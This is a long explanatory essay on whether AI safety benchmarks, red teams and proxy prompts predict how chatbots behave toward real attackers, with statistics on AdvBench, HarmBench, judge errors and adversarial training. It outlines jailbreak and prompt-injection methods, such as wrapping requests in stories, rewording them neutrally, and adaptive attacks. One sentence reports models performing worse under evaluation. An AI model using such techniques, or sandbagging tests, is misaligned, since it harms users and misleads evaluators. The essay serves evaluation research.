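# Do safety tests with stand-in prompts and stand-in people predict behaviour toward real adversaries?

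## What is being substituted, and what a substitute has to predict

Safety testing an AI system means checking, usually before release, whether it will cause harm or help someone else cause it. Testers most want to know how the system behaves toward the people most likely to misuse it or be harmed by it. They can rarely test on those people, so they substitute a written list of harmful requests, paid testers, students, or a second language model that plays the user.

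In the simplest case, a company writes 500 harmful requests and types each one into its chatbot. The chatbot refuses all 500, and someone at the company concludes that it will refuse a determined criminal. That may be true, but no criminal took part in the test. The list was a *proxy*, a stand-in for the requests real criminals would make. The criminals are the *target group*, the real people whose behaviour, or whose treatment by the system, the tester wants to predict. A result *transfers* if it also holds for the target group.

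Researchers mostly have good reasons for using proxies. No ethics board would let them give an unguarded model to someone who wants to hurt people. The law also rules out some of what real attackers do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) notes that testers who try to get round an account ban cannot use illegal methods, so experts have to estimate what those methods would add. Some target groups are too small to sample, and people who have found a way past a chatbot's defences have good reason to keep quiet about it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic. Proxies are also cheaper and quicker to use. A list of prompts can easily be run again whenever the model changes, while a trial with people can take months. Most public testing uses the cheaper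 methods. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known risks defined in advance.

### The prompt, the person and the task

A test can replace the prompt, the person or the task, and each replacement can go wrong while the other two are fine.

Testers who use stand-in prompts have to guess what the target group would type. They usually rely on a *fixed benchmark*, a set of test prompts that is written in advance and does not change in response to the system.

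Replacing the person means having someone else write the prompts. A *red team* is a group of people or programs that attacks a system on behalf of its owner or an evaluator to find failures. Its members may differ from criminals in skill, money, patience and motive. The person matters for ordinary users too. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) points out that most safety evaluations look at isolated prompts and responses without considering who is asking or why. Advice on fasting can be harmless to one reader but dangerous to another who has an eating disorder, and a test that contains only the question does not capture that difference.

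When testers replace the task or outcome, they measure something easier to measure than the harm itself, such as how often a model refuses, because they cannot count the crimes. Yu and colleagues warn that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

The company with its 500 requests replaced all three at once. It invented the prompts, nobody involved had a criminal's purpose, and it measured refusals instead of prevented crimes. Social scientists call this general problem external validity. EGAP, a research network on governance, quotes the classic definition in its guide *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*: whether a causal relationship "holds over variation in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes".

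### Level, direction, ranking and effect

A proxy can be good at predicting one thing and useless at predicting another. It may predict the *level* (how often something happens), the *direction* (whether it becomes more or less frequent), the *ranking* (which of two systems does better), or the *effect* of an intervention (how much a new filter, say, changes the outcome). The invented figures below show how a proxy can get some of these right and others wrong. Each figure is the share of attempts in which the system gives harmful help.

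| | Fixed list | Real attackers |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 2% | 30% |
| System B | 6% | 55% |
| System B with a new filter | 3% | 54% |

A is safer than B in both columns, so the list ranks them correctly, but it understates A's failures by a factor of 15 and B's by a factor of about 9. It also shows correctly that the filter reduces failures, but greatly overstates the reduction. The filter halves failures on the list, but removes only one in 55 against attackers. The list is therefore a good guide for a customer choosing between A and B, but it would badly mislead a regulator who wanted to know whether either system's failure rate stays below 5%.

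Programs can keep their ranking on new data even when their scores change, though the evidence for this comes from tests without an adversary. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs long used to compare image-recognition programs. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt it in 2019 by the original method, the programs did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures but kept their order. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, review this and similar studies and conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which program is better far more securely than claims about error rates. *SHELF* (2026) found a similar pattern in programs that sort texts by subject. Their order on synthetic text correlated at 0.88 and 0.78 with their order on two collections of real text, where 1 would mean identical order.

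Tests with similar items don't always rank models similarly. *BenchBrowser* (2026) retrieved items to match a given test, then compared model rankings on those items with rankings on the test itself. Agreement was often much lower than small samples could explain, and sometimes near zero or negative.

Rankings can also reverse because attackers try again. If a request has probability p of succeeding on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose that System C always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80, while System D has a 5% chance of complying with any request on each attempt. With one attempt per request, C fails on 20% of requests and D on 5%. With 50 attempts at each of the same requests, C still fails on 20%, but D fails on 92%.

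The headline number in such studies, the *attack success rate*, can be either the share of attempts or the share of attempted tasks in which the system produced the forbidden result. A criminal who needs only one success cares about the second, which can be much higher when each task is tried repeatedly. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model from Meta. An earlier study had reported that the model complied with 31% of 160 supposedly harmful prompts on a single attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues submitted each of the same prompts 50 times, with the model's randomness turned up, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

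### The linking assumption

Suppose a safety test draws its inputs from a distribution Q, while the inputs the system receives in use follow a distribution P. Let h be 1 when the system's response to an input is harmful and 0 when it is not. The test estimates the average of h over Q, but people want to know the average of h over P. Kaur points out that a clean result on Q places no upper limit on the harm rate over P unless some further assumption connects the two distributions.

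The proof is a single example. Suppose that the chatbot gives harmful help whenever a request comes wrapped in a short story, and never otherwise. If one in 10,000 test inputs has that form, the true harm rate over Q is 0.01%, and a list of 500 will most likely contain no such request. If 95% of criminals use the story trick, the harm rate over P is 95%. A longer list drawn from Q would not repair this. It would only measure the 0.01% more exactly. (How much a clean result proves about Q itself is a separate, statistical question.)

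The *linking assumption* is whatever connects Q to P. Freiesleben and Zezulka state the general rule that a measurement implies a conclusion only when combined with certain assumptions. The assumption is there whether or not anyone writes it down. The company's assumption, which sounds much weaker when written down, would be something like "a chatbot that refuses these 500 requests will refuse whatever a criminal types".

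The link is easy to build when P and Q contain the same kinds of request in different proportions, because a tester can reweight the results. Yu and colleagues do this for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, by multiplying its failure rate in each category by how often that category appears in a collection of real chats. The model refused similar shares of test requests in two categories, 97.8% for self-harm and 95.1% for hateful or toxic content, but the estimated exposure after reweighting is about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate. This method assumes that real requests within a category are as easy to refuse as the test requests, so part of the linking assumption remains within each category.

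There is only limited evidence of how far apart Q and P are in practice. Kaur compared two widely used lists of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that real users had sent to chatbots. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as strongly as they resembled the real queries. But those queries came from ordinary users, who are not the target group of a test about criminals. The lists could differ greatly from everyday chat and still be quite close to real attacks, as their designers presumably hoped. Checking this would require a collection of real attacks to compare them with.

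Clymer and colleagues wrote out a full linking argument for a hypothetical developer whose red team tries to get dangerous help out of a chatbot. It needs at least four claims:

- The test requests are representative of what misusers would ask.
- The safeguards in the test are no stronger than the ones in use.
- The red teamers are on average more competent than novice misusers, with competitive resources and strong incentives.
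- The model behaves in the test as it does in deployment.

Expert assessment is the only support offered for the first claim. The fourth claim cannot be taken for granted, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere.

### When the attacker chooses the inputs

An adversary can change P, which this section has so far treated as fixed but unknown to testers. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) starts from the observation that attack data are not independent draws from one distribution, because someone produces them to fool the system.

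An *adaptive attacker* changes each attempt based on how the system answered the last one. Suppose a criminal asks a chatbot directly for a phishing email and is refused. The criminal then asks for it as part of a story, gets the email, and tells some friends. Within weeks, most criminal requests are stories. The company trains the chatbot to refuse stories, and the criminals switch to something else, perhaps another language. If the company had blocked stories from the start, the criminals would never have settled on them. P therefore depends on the defences in place, so there is no single P to sample from.

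*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys cases in which deploying a model changes the data it then meets, such as a navigation app that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that it stops being the fastest. In the survey's notation, D(θ) is the data distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Adversarial attacks fit the same scheme. The quantity that matters is the average loss of model θ on D(θ), so changing the model also changes the inputs it should be tested on. Even a perfect record of last year's real attacks is therefore only a proxy for this year's, because those attackers were working against last year's defences.

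*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested Gemini, Google's AI model, against malicious instructions hidden in emails or other material that the model reads on a user's behalf. Many defences that did well against a fixed set of attacks failed after small adjustments to the attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed attacks with adaptive ones, which are adjusted to get past a defence. Across a set of defences on one small model, Qwen3-4B, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time on average and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. On a second small model the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences that looked strongest against fixed attacks let through as many as 50% of adaptive ones, which suggests that fixed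 attacks don't reliably rank defences either. The adaptive attackers in both studies were researchers or their programs, so they too were stand-ins for real adversaries.

### Errors in both directions

In most of these examples, the proxy makes the system look safer than it is with the target group, but a proxy can also make a system look more dangerous than it is.

One way is to fill the list with requests that are not harmful. Among the 160 prompts mentioned above, Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A chatbot that answers it does nothing wrong but is still marked as failing. They also judged that answering the ten prompts about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be plainly acceptable in two.

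The judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, can make one system look safer than it is and another look more dangerous in the same comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge misses 24% of the successful attacks on the first system and counts 16% of its harmless answers as successes. For the second system, the error rates are 10% and 30%. The judge's errors account for the entire 14-point difference between the measured rates.

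Test conditions can also overstate the danger. Shi and colleagues attacked the bare Gemini model, while the product that customers use has further protections. Some testers overstate the danger on purpose. Clymer and colleagues want red teamers who are better than the novices they stand in for, so that any error is on the side of caution. But they also warn that evaluations that are too conservative risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies needlessly.

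These errors can run in opposite directions without cancelling out. A red team of experts working for one week may overstate the danger because its members are skilled, and understate it because a real attacker has all year. The final percentage doesn't show which error was larger unless it is compared with results from the target group.

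## Fixed lists of harmful requests

The company with 500 harmful requests is imaginary, but researchers run much the same test all the time. They often take their requests from published lists, of which the best known are AdvBench, with 520 requests, and HarmBench, with 400 in text form. More than 5,700 papers have cited these two or the main lists derived from them, according to Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*. AdvBench was also the most reused dataset in the 76 papers on red teaming that Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *What Counts as Attack Success?*

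### Who wrote the lists

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench to measure how well a new attack worked. The researchers wrote 50 harmful instructions by hand, then showed five at a time to an "uncensored" language model, one without the usual training to refuse, and asked it for ten more. The paper describes 500 instructions, but the released file holds 520. A typical instruction is to write a tutorial on identity theft. An attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt at the task, which a person may have to judge.

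Zou and colleagues point out that most safety-trained models already refused such requests when asked directly. This suited their purpose, which was to test whether their attack could turn a refusal into an answer. But it also makes the list an easy test when used without an attack. Even in 2023, anyone would have expected a safety-trained model to refuse nearly all of the requests.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) chose the requests in *HarmBench* more carefully. They had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of four AI companies, and several of the team then wrote requests for things that would break laws or widely held norms. They tried to remove any request that many people might make for innocent reasons. Of the 400 text items, 200 are plain requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, and 100 come with a passage that the model has to use, such as a voter's profile for writing that voter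 a misleading email.

HarmBench includes items with a passage because a chatbot adds little danger if a search engine gives the same help. One of the researchers searched Google for answers to 20 items from each of several lists, and found answers to half of the sampled AdvBench items and none of the sampled HarmBench items with a passage. So a model that fails on AdvBench may often be giving information that a criminal could already find.

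HarmBench uses a language model to judge responses to all requests except those involving copyright. The judge counts an attack as successful if the tested model carried out the request or clearly tried to, even if the resulting code doesn't work. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's safety measures from its competence. The score therefore measures willingness to help and gives little indication of how useful the help is.

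Researchers use these lists to argue that an attack or a defence works, or that one model is safer than another. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which proposes a defence against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), still includes all 520 AdvBench requests in its test. AI companies also present results on sets of harmful prompts as evidence that a model is safe enough to release, which is a larger claim.

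### What a clean result proves

Kaur asks how much that evidence is worth when a model refuses every request. Kaur works for a security vendor that may gain from doubts about existing tests, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

If each request has the same probability p of getting a harmful answer, and the results are independent, the chance of no harmful answers to n requests is (1 − p)^n. A system that fails once in 1,000 requests would therefore pass a test of 520 requests with no harmful answers about 59% of the time (0.999^520 ≈ 0.594). If it received a million similar requests, it would give about 1,000 harmful answers. Kaur calls a clean pass by a system with a real failure rate *false certification*.

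The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate. We look for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^520 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) ≈ 0.0057.

Zero failures in 520 trials give a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, or about one in 174. (Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.) A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every trial. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.57%.

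| True failure rate | Chance of a clean run on 520 requests | Requests needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

AdvBench has enough prompts for the first row but far too few for the others. Kaur concludes that evaluators who worry about rare and catastrophic failures should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for longer lists.

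Comparing two systems takes more requests than bounding the failure rate of one. Kaur's simulation found that if one system fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, a test with 400 requests has a 19% chance of detecting the difference, and one with 520 has a 23% chance. An 80% chance would take about 3,700 requests per system. These figures assume that each system gets its own sample of requests. Researchers normally give both systems the same list, which can make the comparison somewhat more precise.

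The 0.57% bound applies to the process that generated the requests, treating them as a random sample from a larger pool. For AdvBench, that pool would be whatever an uncensored 2023 model writes after seeing five examples from a research team. HarmBench consists of hand-picked requests, so it has no obvious pool.

### When prompts repeat one another

Two of the 15 sample instructions in Zou and colleagues' paper are about how to steal someone's identity. A model that refuses one will very probably refuse the other, so we learn little from testing the second. But the formula above counts them as two separate pieces of evidence.

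Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size, here the number of prompts, by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The result is the effective sample size. In the formula, m is the average number of prompts in a cluster of similar ones, and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. If ρ is 0, a paraphrase is as informative as a new request. If ρ is 1, every paraphrase gets the same result, so the cluster counts as one trial.

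With clusters of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. With clusters of 25 and the same correlation, the design effect is 3.4 and the equivalent falls to about 153, which would raise the upper bound after a clean run from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the earlier formula is only a rule of thumb, and recommends a model that represents the clusters directly. Under both methods, clustering makes a clean pass by an unsafe system more likely.

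AdvBench contains many near-duplicate prompts. Golchin and Wetter, of the data company Labelbox, scored the similarity of each pair of prompts on a scale where 1 means identical. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of the prompts had a near-duplicate. At 0.85, only about 11% had none, compared with almost 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% duplicated at 0.85. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) reports less duplication in AdvBench. It removed near-duplicates at a nominal threshold of 0.85 and kept 360 of the 520 prompts. The two studies count duplicates differently and may have used different software to score similarity, so a threshold of 0.85 needn't mean the same thing in both.

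Neither figure is an estimate of ρ. A model can respond differently to two prompts that look alike, or refuse two different-looking prompts for the same reason. Estimating ρ requires the model's results, including some failures.

Applying many attacks to the same requests also creates clusters of related results. *AlcaTRAz* tries 1,120 requests in 23 versions each, one plain and 22 with different attacks, for a total of 25,760 prompts. If results for versions of the same request had a correlation of 0.1, these prompts would give about as much information as 8,050 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, they would give about as much as 2,150.

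Sampling several answers to one prompt has the same effect, and it can leave readers unsure what a percentage refers to. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts (1.2%) drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of these responses were more harmful than the refusal. The share of responses matters more than the share of prompts to someone who sends one message and reads one reply.

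### How close the lists come to real requests

Better statistics would not help if the requests were unlike the ones that matter. The 9,089 real queries that Kaur compared with AdvBench and HarmBench came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Average similarity, measured by shared words, was about 0.18 within the benchmarks and 0.057 between the benchmarks and the real queries. Measured by meaning, the figures were almost the same, at 0.19 and 0.055.

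This is weaker evidence than it looks. The questions in a list about cooking would resemble each other more than they resembled general chat, even if the list represented cooks' questions well. The real queries also came from ordinary users, not attackers. Another of Kaur's measurements may be stronger evidence. As whole collections, AdvBench and HarmBench are about as far from each other as they are from ordinary chat, so they can't both be very close to real attacks, whatever real attacks look like.

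Only data from real attacks could settle the question. Public chat logs contain some attacks, but researchers have to identify them. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) searched 2.2 million conversations and labelled about 110,000 as jailbreak attempts, using software that scores how toxic the user's words are. This method can count an insult as an attack and may miss a polite request for help with a bomb. They found that the conversations labelled as attacks were hardly more complex than ordinary chat, but the sample would not have included an attacker who avoided toxic language.

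Two collections have appeared since July 2026, when Kaur knew of no large public one, and both fill part of the gap:

- Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, merged 20 public datasets into one with 444,498 distinct attack instructions. It covers prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or its user, and leaves out plain lists of harmful requests. Much of it comes from competitions, including the failed attempts.
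- Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, set up decoy servers that appeared to run language models and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses in 84 days. This is real uninvited traffic, some of it plainly hostile, but most of it consisted of programs checking what was on the server.

Earlier in the year, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) had searched 1.2 billion web addresses for injections planted on real pages. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes how language models wrote the 82,728 adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak, a widely used set, by applying tactics seen in real use to ready-made requests. None of these is a large record of what people with harmful aims ask chatbots. AI companies presumably have such records, and some replay past conversations to test new models, but outsiders can't compare the public lists with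 private logs.

Competition data offer a hint about real adversaries. Damianakis and Psounis found that adaptive attackers competing in one contest favoured kinds of manipulation that common benchmarks undersample. The contestants weren't criminals, but unlike people who write benchmarks, they were trying to win.

Golchin and Wetter think the wording is the main problem. The lists are full of openly incriminating phrases, such as "without getting caught", that they say even an unskilled criminal would rarely type. When they had a language model rewrite the requests in neutral terms, the average success rate across ten models rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench. Some of the rewritten requests also had a fictional setting, and another language model judged whether the answers were still of practical use, so part of the increase may come from less dangerous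 answers. Still, an increase this large suggests that many refusals depended on the wording. Golchin and Wetter assert that real criminals write more like the rewritten versions than the original lists, but they did not measure this.

### What counts as a success

So far, treating p as the rate of harmful answers has assumed agreement on which answers are harmful and how to count them. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates should be compared only if the underlying quantities are worth comparing (*conceptual coherence*) and the reported rates measure those quantities (*measurement validity*). To check either condition, a reader needs to know what counts as success, which requests the test is supposed to represent, and what the attacker may do.

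Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. An earlier study had reported that its own attack succeeded on 89% of requests and the attack from the AdvBench paper on 31%. The study generated 392 answers to each request for its own attack and picked the one that looked most harmful, but generated only one answer for the other attack. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts, so much of the reported advantage might have come from the extra attempts. Chouldechova's team likens this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

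Judges affect validity. If a system's true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

(share of real successes that the judge catches) × α + (share of harmless answers that it flags) × (1 − α).

When harmful answers are rare, α is close to 0 and the second term can dominate. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers, a system that never gives harmful answers will still have a measured rate of about 3%.

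Wan and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters. They attacked two older Meta models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with all 520 AdvBench requests and had each of eight automated judges from the literature score all 1,040 answers. One of the researchers labelled every answer by hand and found success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The automated judges' success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

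An automated tool's total can be close to a human's even when the two flag mostly different answers. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 58 answers and the human annotator flagged 48, but only 13 answers were in both sets. Many of the tool's false alarms were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. It also missed many answers in which the model had written the requested misinformation, a category the tool doesn't cover.

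The choice of judge could change which model looked safer. With HarmBench's judge, Llama 2 looked more vulnerable, at 4.4% against 1.9% for Llama 3, though this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With OpenAI's tool, Llama 3 looked more vulnerable, at 7.7% against 3.5% for Llama 2. With each of the other six judges, the two models were within a percentage point of each other. With all eight judges, a second attack had a success rate 58 to 91 percentage points higher than the first. Large differences seem to persist when the judge changes, but differences of a few points may not.

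The judges disagree partly because they use different criteria. A judge may assess whether the model did as it was told or whether the result could hurt anyone, and an absurd fake news story can meet the first criterion but not the second. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. The hand labels are one person's judgement, so we can compare the judges against them but can't be certain which judge was right.

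Finding no failures is also weaker evidence of safety if the judge misses harmful answers. In this experiment, HarmBench's judge missed 21 of the 48 successes, so it caught about 56%. If it caught the same share elsewhere, then after zero detected failures in 520 independent trials, the upper bound on the true failure rate would be about 1% instead of 0.57%.

### What fixed lists are good for

One argument for fixed lists is that they make results comparable. Mazeika and colleagues found that papers on automated attacks before HarmBench used at least nine different set-ups. The maximum length of the model's answer, which the papers had not standardised, could alone change the success rate by up to 30%. Using the same set-up throughout, the team compared 18 attacks on 33 models and found that no attack worked on every model, no model withstood every attack, and larger models were no harder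 to attack than smaller ones of the same family. These findings would have been hard to establish if each team had written its own requests and chosen its own judge.

Repeatability also makes lists useful for *regression testing*, which means rerunning a test after each change to check whether anything has broken. If a model answered three of 520 requests last month and answers 40 today, its developers have a problem even if no criminal would use those words. A fall from 40 to three is harder to interpret, because developers may have trained the model on the same or similar prompts. HarmBench's rules forbid tuning on its test items, but the items are public, and Kaur would prefer independent bodies to keep some lists private.

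Kaur also thinks that critics of benchmarks have gone too far, and a simple calculation supports this for common harms. Suppose a system gives harmful answers either 1% or 0.5% of the time, and we don't know which. A clean run on 520 independent requests shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. Even a run with one failure shifts them in the same direction by a factor of about 7, since a system with the higher rate would fail about five times on average. For rarer harms, with candidate rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

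These calculations still describe only the requests on the list, which may differ from those criminals make. But a harmful answer that others can reproduce shows that the model can give that answer, even if the request was unrepresentative. A run with no harmful answers is more convincing if the evaluator also runs the list on a model known to be unsafe (a positive control), since a test that never detects anything will pass every model.

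## Safety training on invented examples

AI companies use invented requests to train their models as well as to test them, so the training examples are proxies too. A developer hopes that a model which has learned to refuse thousands of made-up criminals will also refuse a real one. If the model learned something narrower, a test made of similar examples won't reveal it.

### What the examples leave open

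A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. That stage does not teach it to refuse a request for a phishing email. Safety training comes afterwards and usually uses two methods.

In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers collect pairs of a prompt x and a desired response y, such as a request for a phishing email and a polite refusal. People write some of these pairs and language models write others. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to increase the sum of log p_θ(y | x) over all the pairs, which makes the desired responses more probable. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and a grader (a person, another model or a short program) scores them. Training then makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers can teach a model to resist injected instructions in the same way. They hide a command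 in a web page that the model has to summarise, and reward responses that ignore the command and summarise the page.

Both methods reward behaviour on the examples, and many rules can produce the same behaviour there. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse 1,000 bluntly worded requests for weapons and to answer 1,000 polite questions about cooking. The intended rule, "don't help people hurt others", gets every example right. But so do these:

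- Refuse anything that mentions a weapon.
- Refuse anything that sounds aggressive.
- Don't help people hurt others, but only in ordinary chat.

All four rules earn the same training score, so the score doesn't favour the intended one. A model that learned the first alternative would turn away a historian who asks about siege engines. The second would lead it to help a criminal who asks politely, and the third might fail once the model can send emails and run programs. Researchers call these alternatives *shortcuts*. When Golchin and Wetter reworded requests in neutral terms, success rates rose sharply, roughly as one would expect if the models had partly learned to refuse a style of writing.

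### Two explanations from 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), the best-known account of why safety training fails, proposes two causes. The first is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can word a request so that refusing it would conflict with the first two objectives. The second is *mismatched generalization*. A model's general training covers far more varied material than its safety training, so the model can understand requests in forms it was never trained to refuse.

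To test the idea, Wei and colleagues designed attacks around each cause and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The attacks drew on-topic answers, accurate or not, to more than 96% of the prompts. When they reworded some attacks so that refusing no longer clashed with the other objectives, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. This is decent evidence for the first cause, at least in GPT-4.

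The attacks succeeded on all 32 prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming, even though the companies had used such examples to guide their safety training. The models had learned to refuse these requests as the red teams wrote them, but they refused much less reliably when the requests took other forms.

More varied training examples should help with gaps in coverage but would not remove a conflict between objectives. Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem, since a larger model can understand more kinds of request that its safety training never covered. They argued for *safety-capability parity*, meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

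All three models are now obsolete, but researchers still use the two explanations. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats them as a prominent hypothesis and adds that the specific reasons for failure remain poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks combining techniques the tested model could resist individually provide support for mismatched generalization.

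### Training against an attacker that adapts

If gaps in coverage are the problem, developers could look for them during training and fill them. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, tried this at OpenAI with GPT-5-Mini, one of the company's smaller models. They wanted it to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, a fixed order of priority for conflicting instructions. The system message, from the company that provides the model, comes first, followed by instructions from the developer of the application, then the user, and finally any text that a tool returns, such as a web page.

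The rule has an exact form. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set of responses that would satisfy the i-th party in the order. Going down the order,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set contains anything, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for a reply in French, the model should reply in French. If the user asks for the PIN, no response can satisfy both the system message and the user, and the model should ignore the request.

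Each training task has a high-priority instruction, a short Python program that checks whether a response obeyed it, and an empty slot for an attack. The instructions are simple, such as including a certain word, writing valid JSON (a standard data format) or keeping a PIN secret. Guo and colleagues kept them simple so that a failure would mean the model had obeyed the wrong party rather than found the task too hard. They left out anything a program could not grade objectively, which excluded ordinary jailbreaks.

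A second language model, the attacker, fills the slot. It has no safety guardrails. It drafts a message, tries it on the current version of the model in training, checks whether the response passed, and revises the message until it runs out of tries. The final message completes the training example. The model in training then answers it several times, and reinforcement learning favours the answers that pass the check. Since the attacker always works against the latest version, the examples get harder as the model improves, but they can only cover weaknesses that the attacker can find.

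Guo and colleagues worried in particular that a model would learn the shortcut "if you see a password, refuse". To discourage this, they added harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a question about a password that the system message describes as not confidential, and counted a refusal as a failure. They also trained a version without these examples. A test consisting only of attacks would have ranked that version first, because its average score for resisting attacks was slightly higher (95.7% against 94.1%). But it was worse at not refusing harmless requests (83.1% against 95.0%) and scored lower for helpfulness in sensitive conversations (61.3% against 77.3%).

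The full training helped on almost every test with fixed attacks. Guo and colleagues report 12 tests of conflicting instructions that used tasks from outside the training set, and the average failure rate across them fell from about 11% to 5%. Failures fell from 24% to 9% on one version of TensorTrust, a set of attacks from an online game, but stayed at 14% on a test of conflicts between the system message and the developer.

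In tests of injected instructions, the failure rate after the training fell from 56% to zero on OpenAI's internal set, but only from 12% to 9% on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark. Someone who saw only the first result might think the training had solved the problem.

The training also made the model safer on harmful requests, though it had included none. When the system message contained a written safety policy, unsafe behaviour on OpenAI's set of difficult conversations fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The model's general quality fell slightly. Its answers beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, 66% of the time, down from 71%.

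### What 127 paid workers could do

Guo and colleagues then recruited 127 remote workers across the United States, with education ranging from a high school diploma to a PhD. Each worker received ten assignments, which each paired one version of the model with one of the 19 kinds of task in the training set. The workers could see how the model responded and try something else, which was not possible with the fixed attacks.

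OpenAI put $30 into a pot for every worker on a pairing, and the workers who succeeded shared it. Most pairings had 17 workers, so the pot was usually $510. A worker who was the only one to get past a difficult defence would collect the whole pot, which rewarded persistence and discouraged workers from sharing tricks.

| Version attacked | Average attempts per task | Success per task | Success per attempt |
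|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5-Mini after training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

Each row had 265 to 271 tasks, so a "task" here seems to mean one worker's assignment. The success rate per task is much higher because a task counts as a success even if the worker fails 40 times before succeeding.

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 33 attempts at a 1.5% success rate would beat about 39% of tasks, close to the 36.2% that the workers beat. For the trained model, 52 attempts at 0.4% would beat about 19%, but the workers beat only 11.7%. Successes against the trained model were probably concentrated in a few tasks, though part of the difference could come from rounding or from how Guo and colleagues averaged the rates.

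Training cut the share of beaten tasks to about a third of its earlier level, which is the relevant measure for an attacker with time to spare. If the company closes accounts after repeated violations, the number of attempts per beaten task matters more. Counting attempts on all tasks, that number rose from about 91 before training to 448 afterwards. The workers also made about 60% more attempts per task against the trained model, so their lower success rate did not come from giving up sooner.

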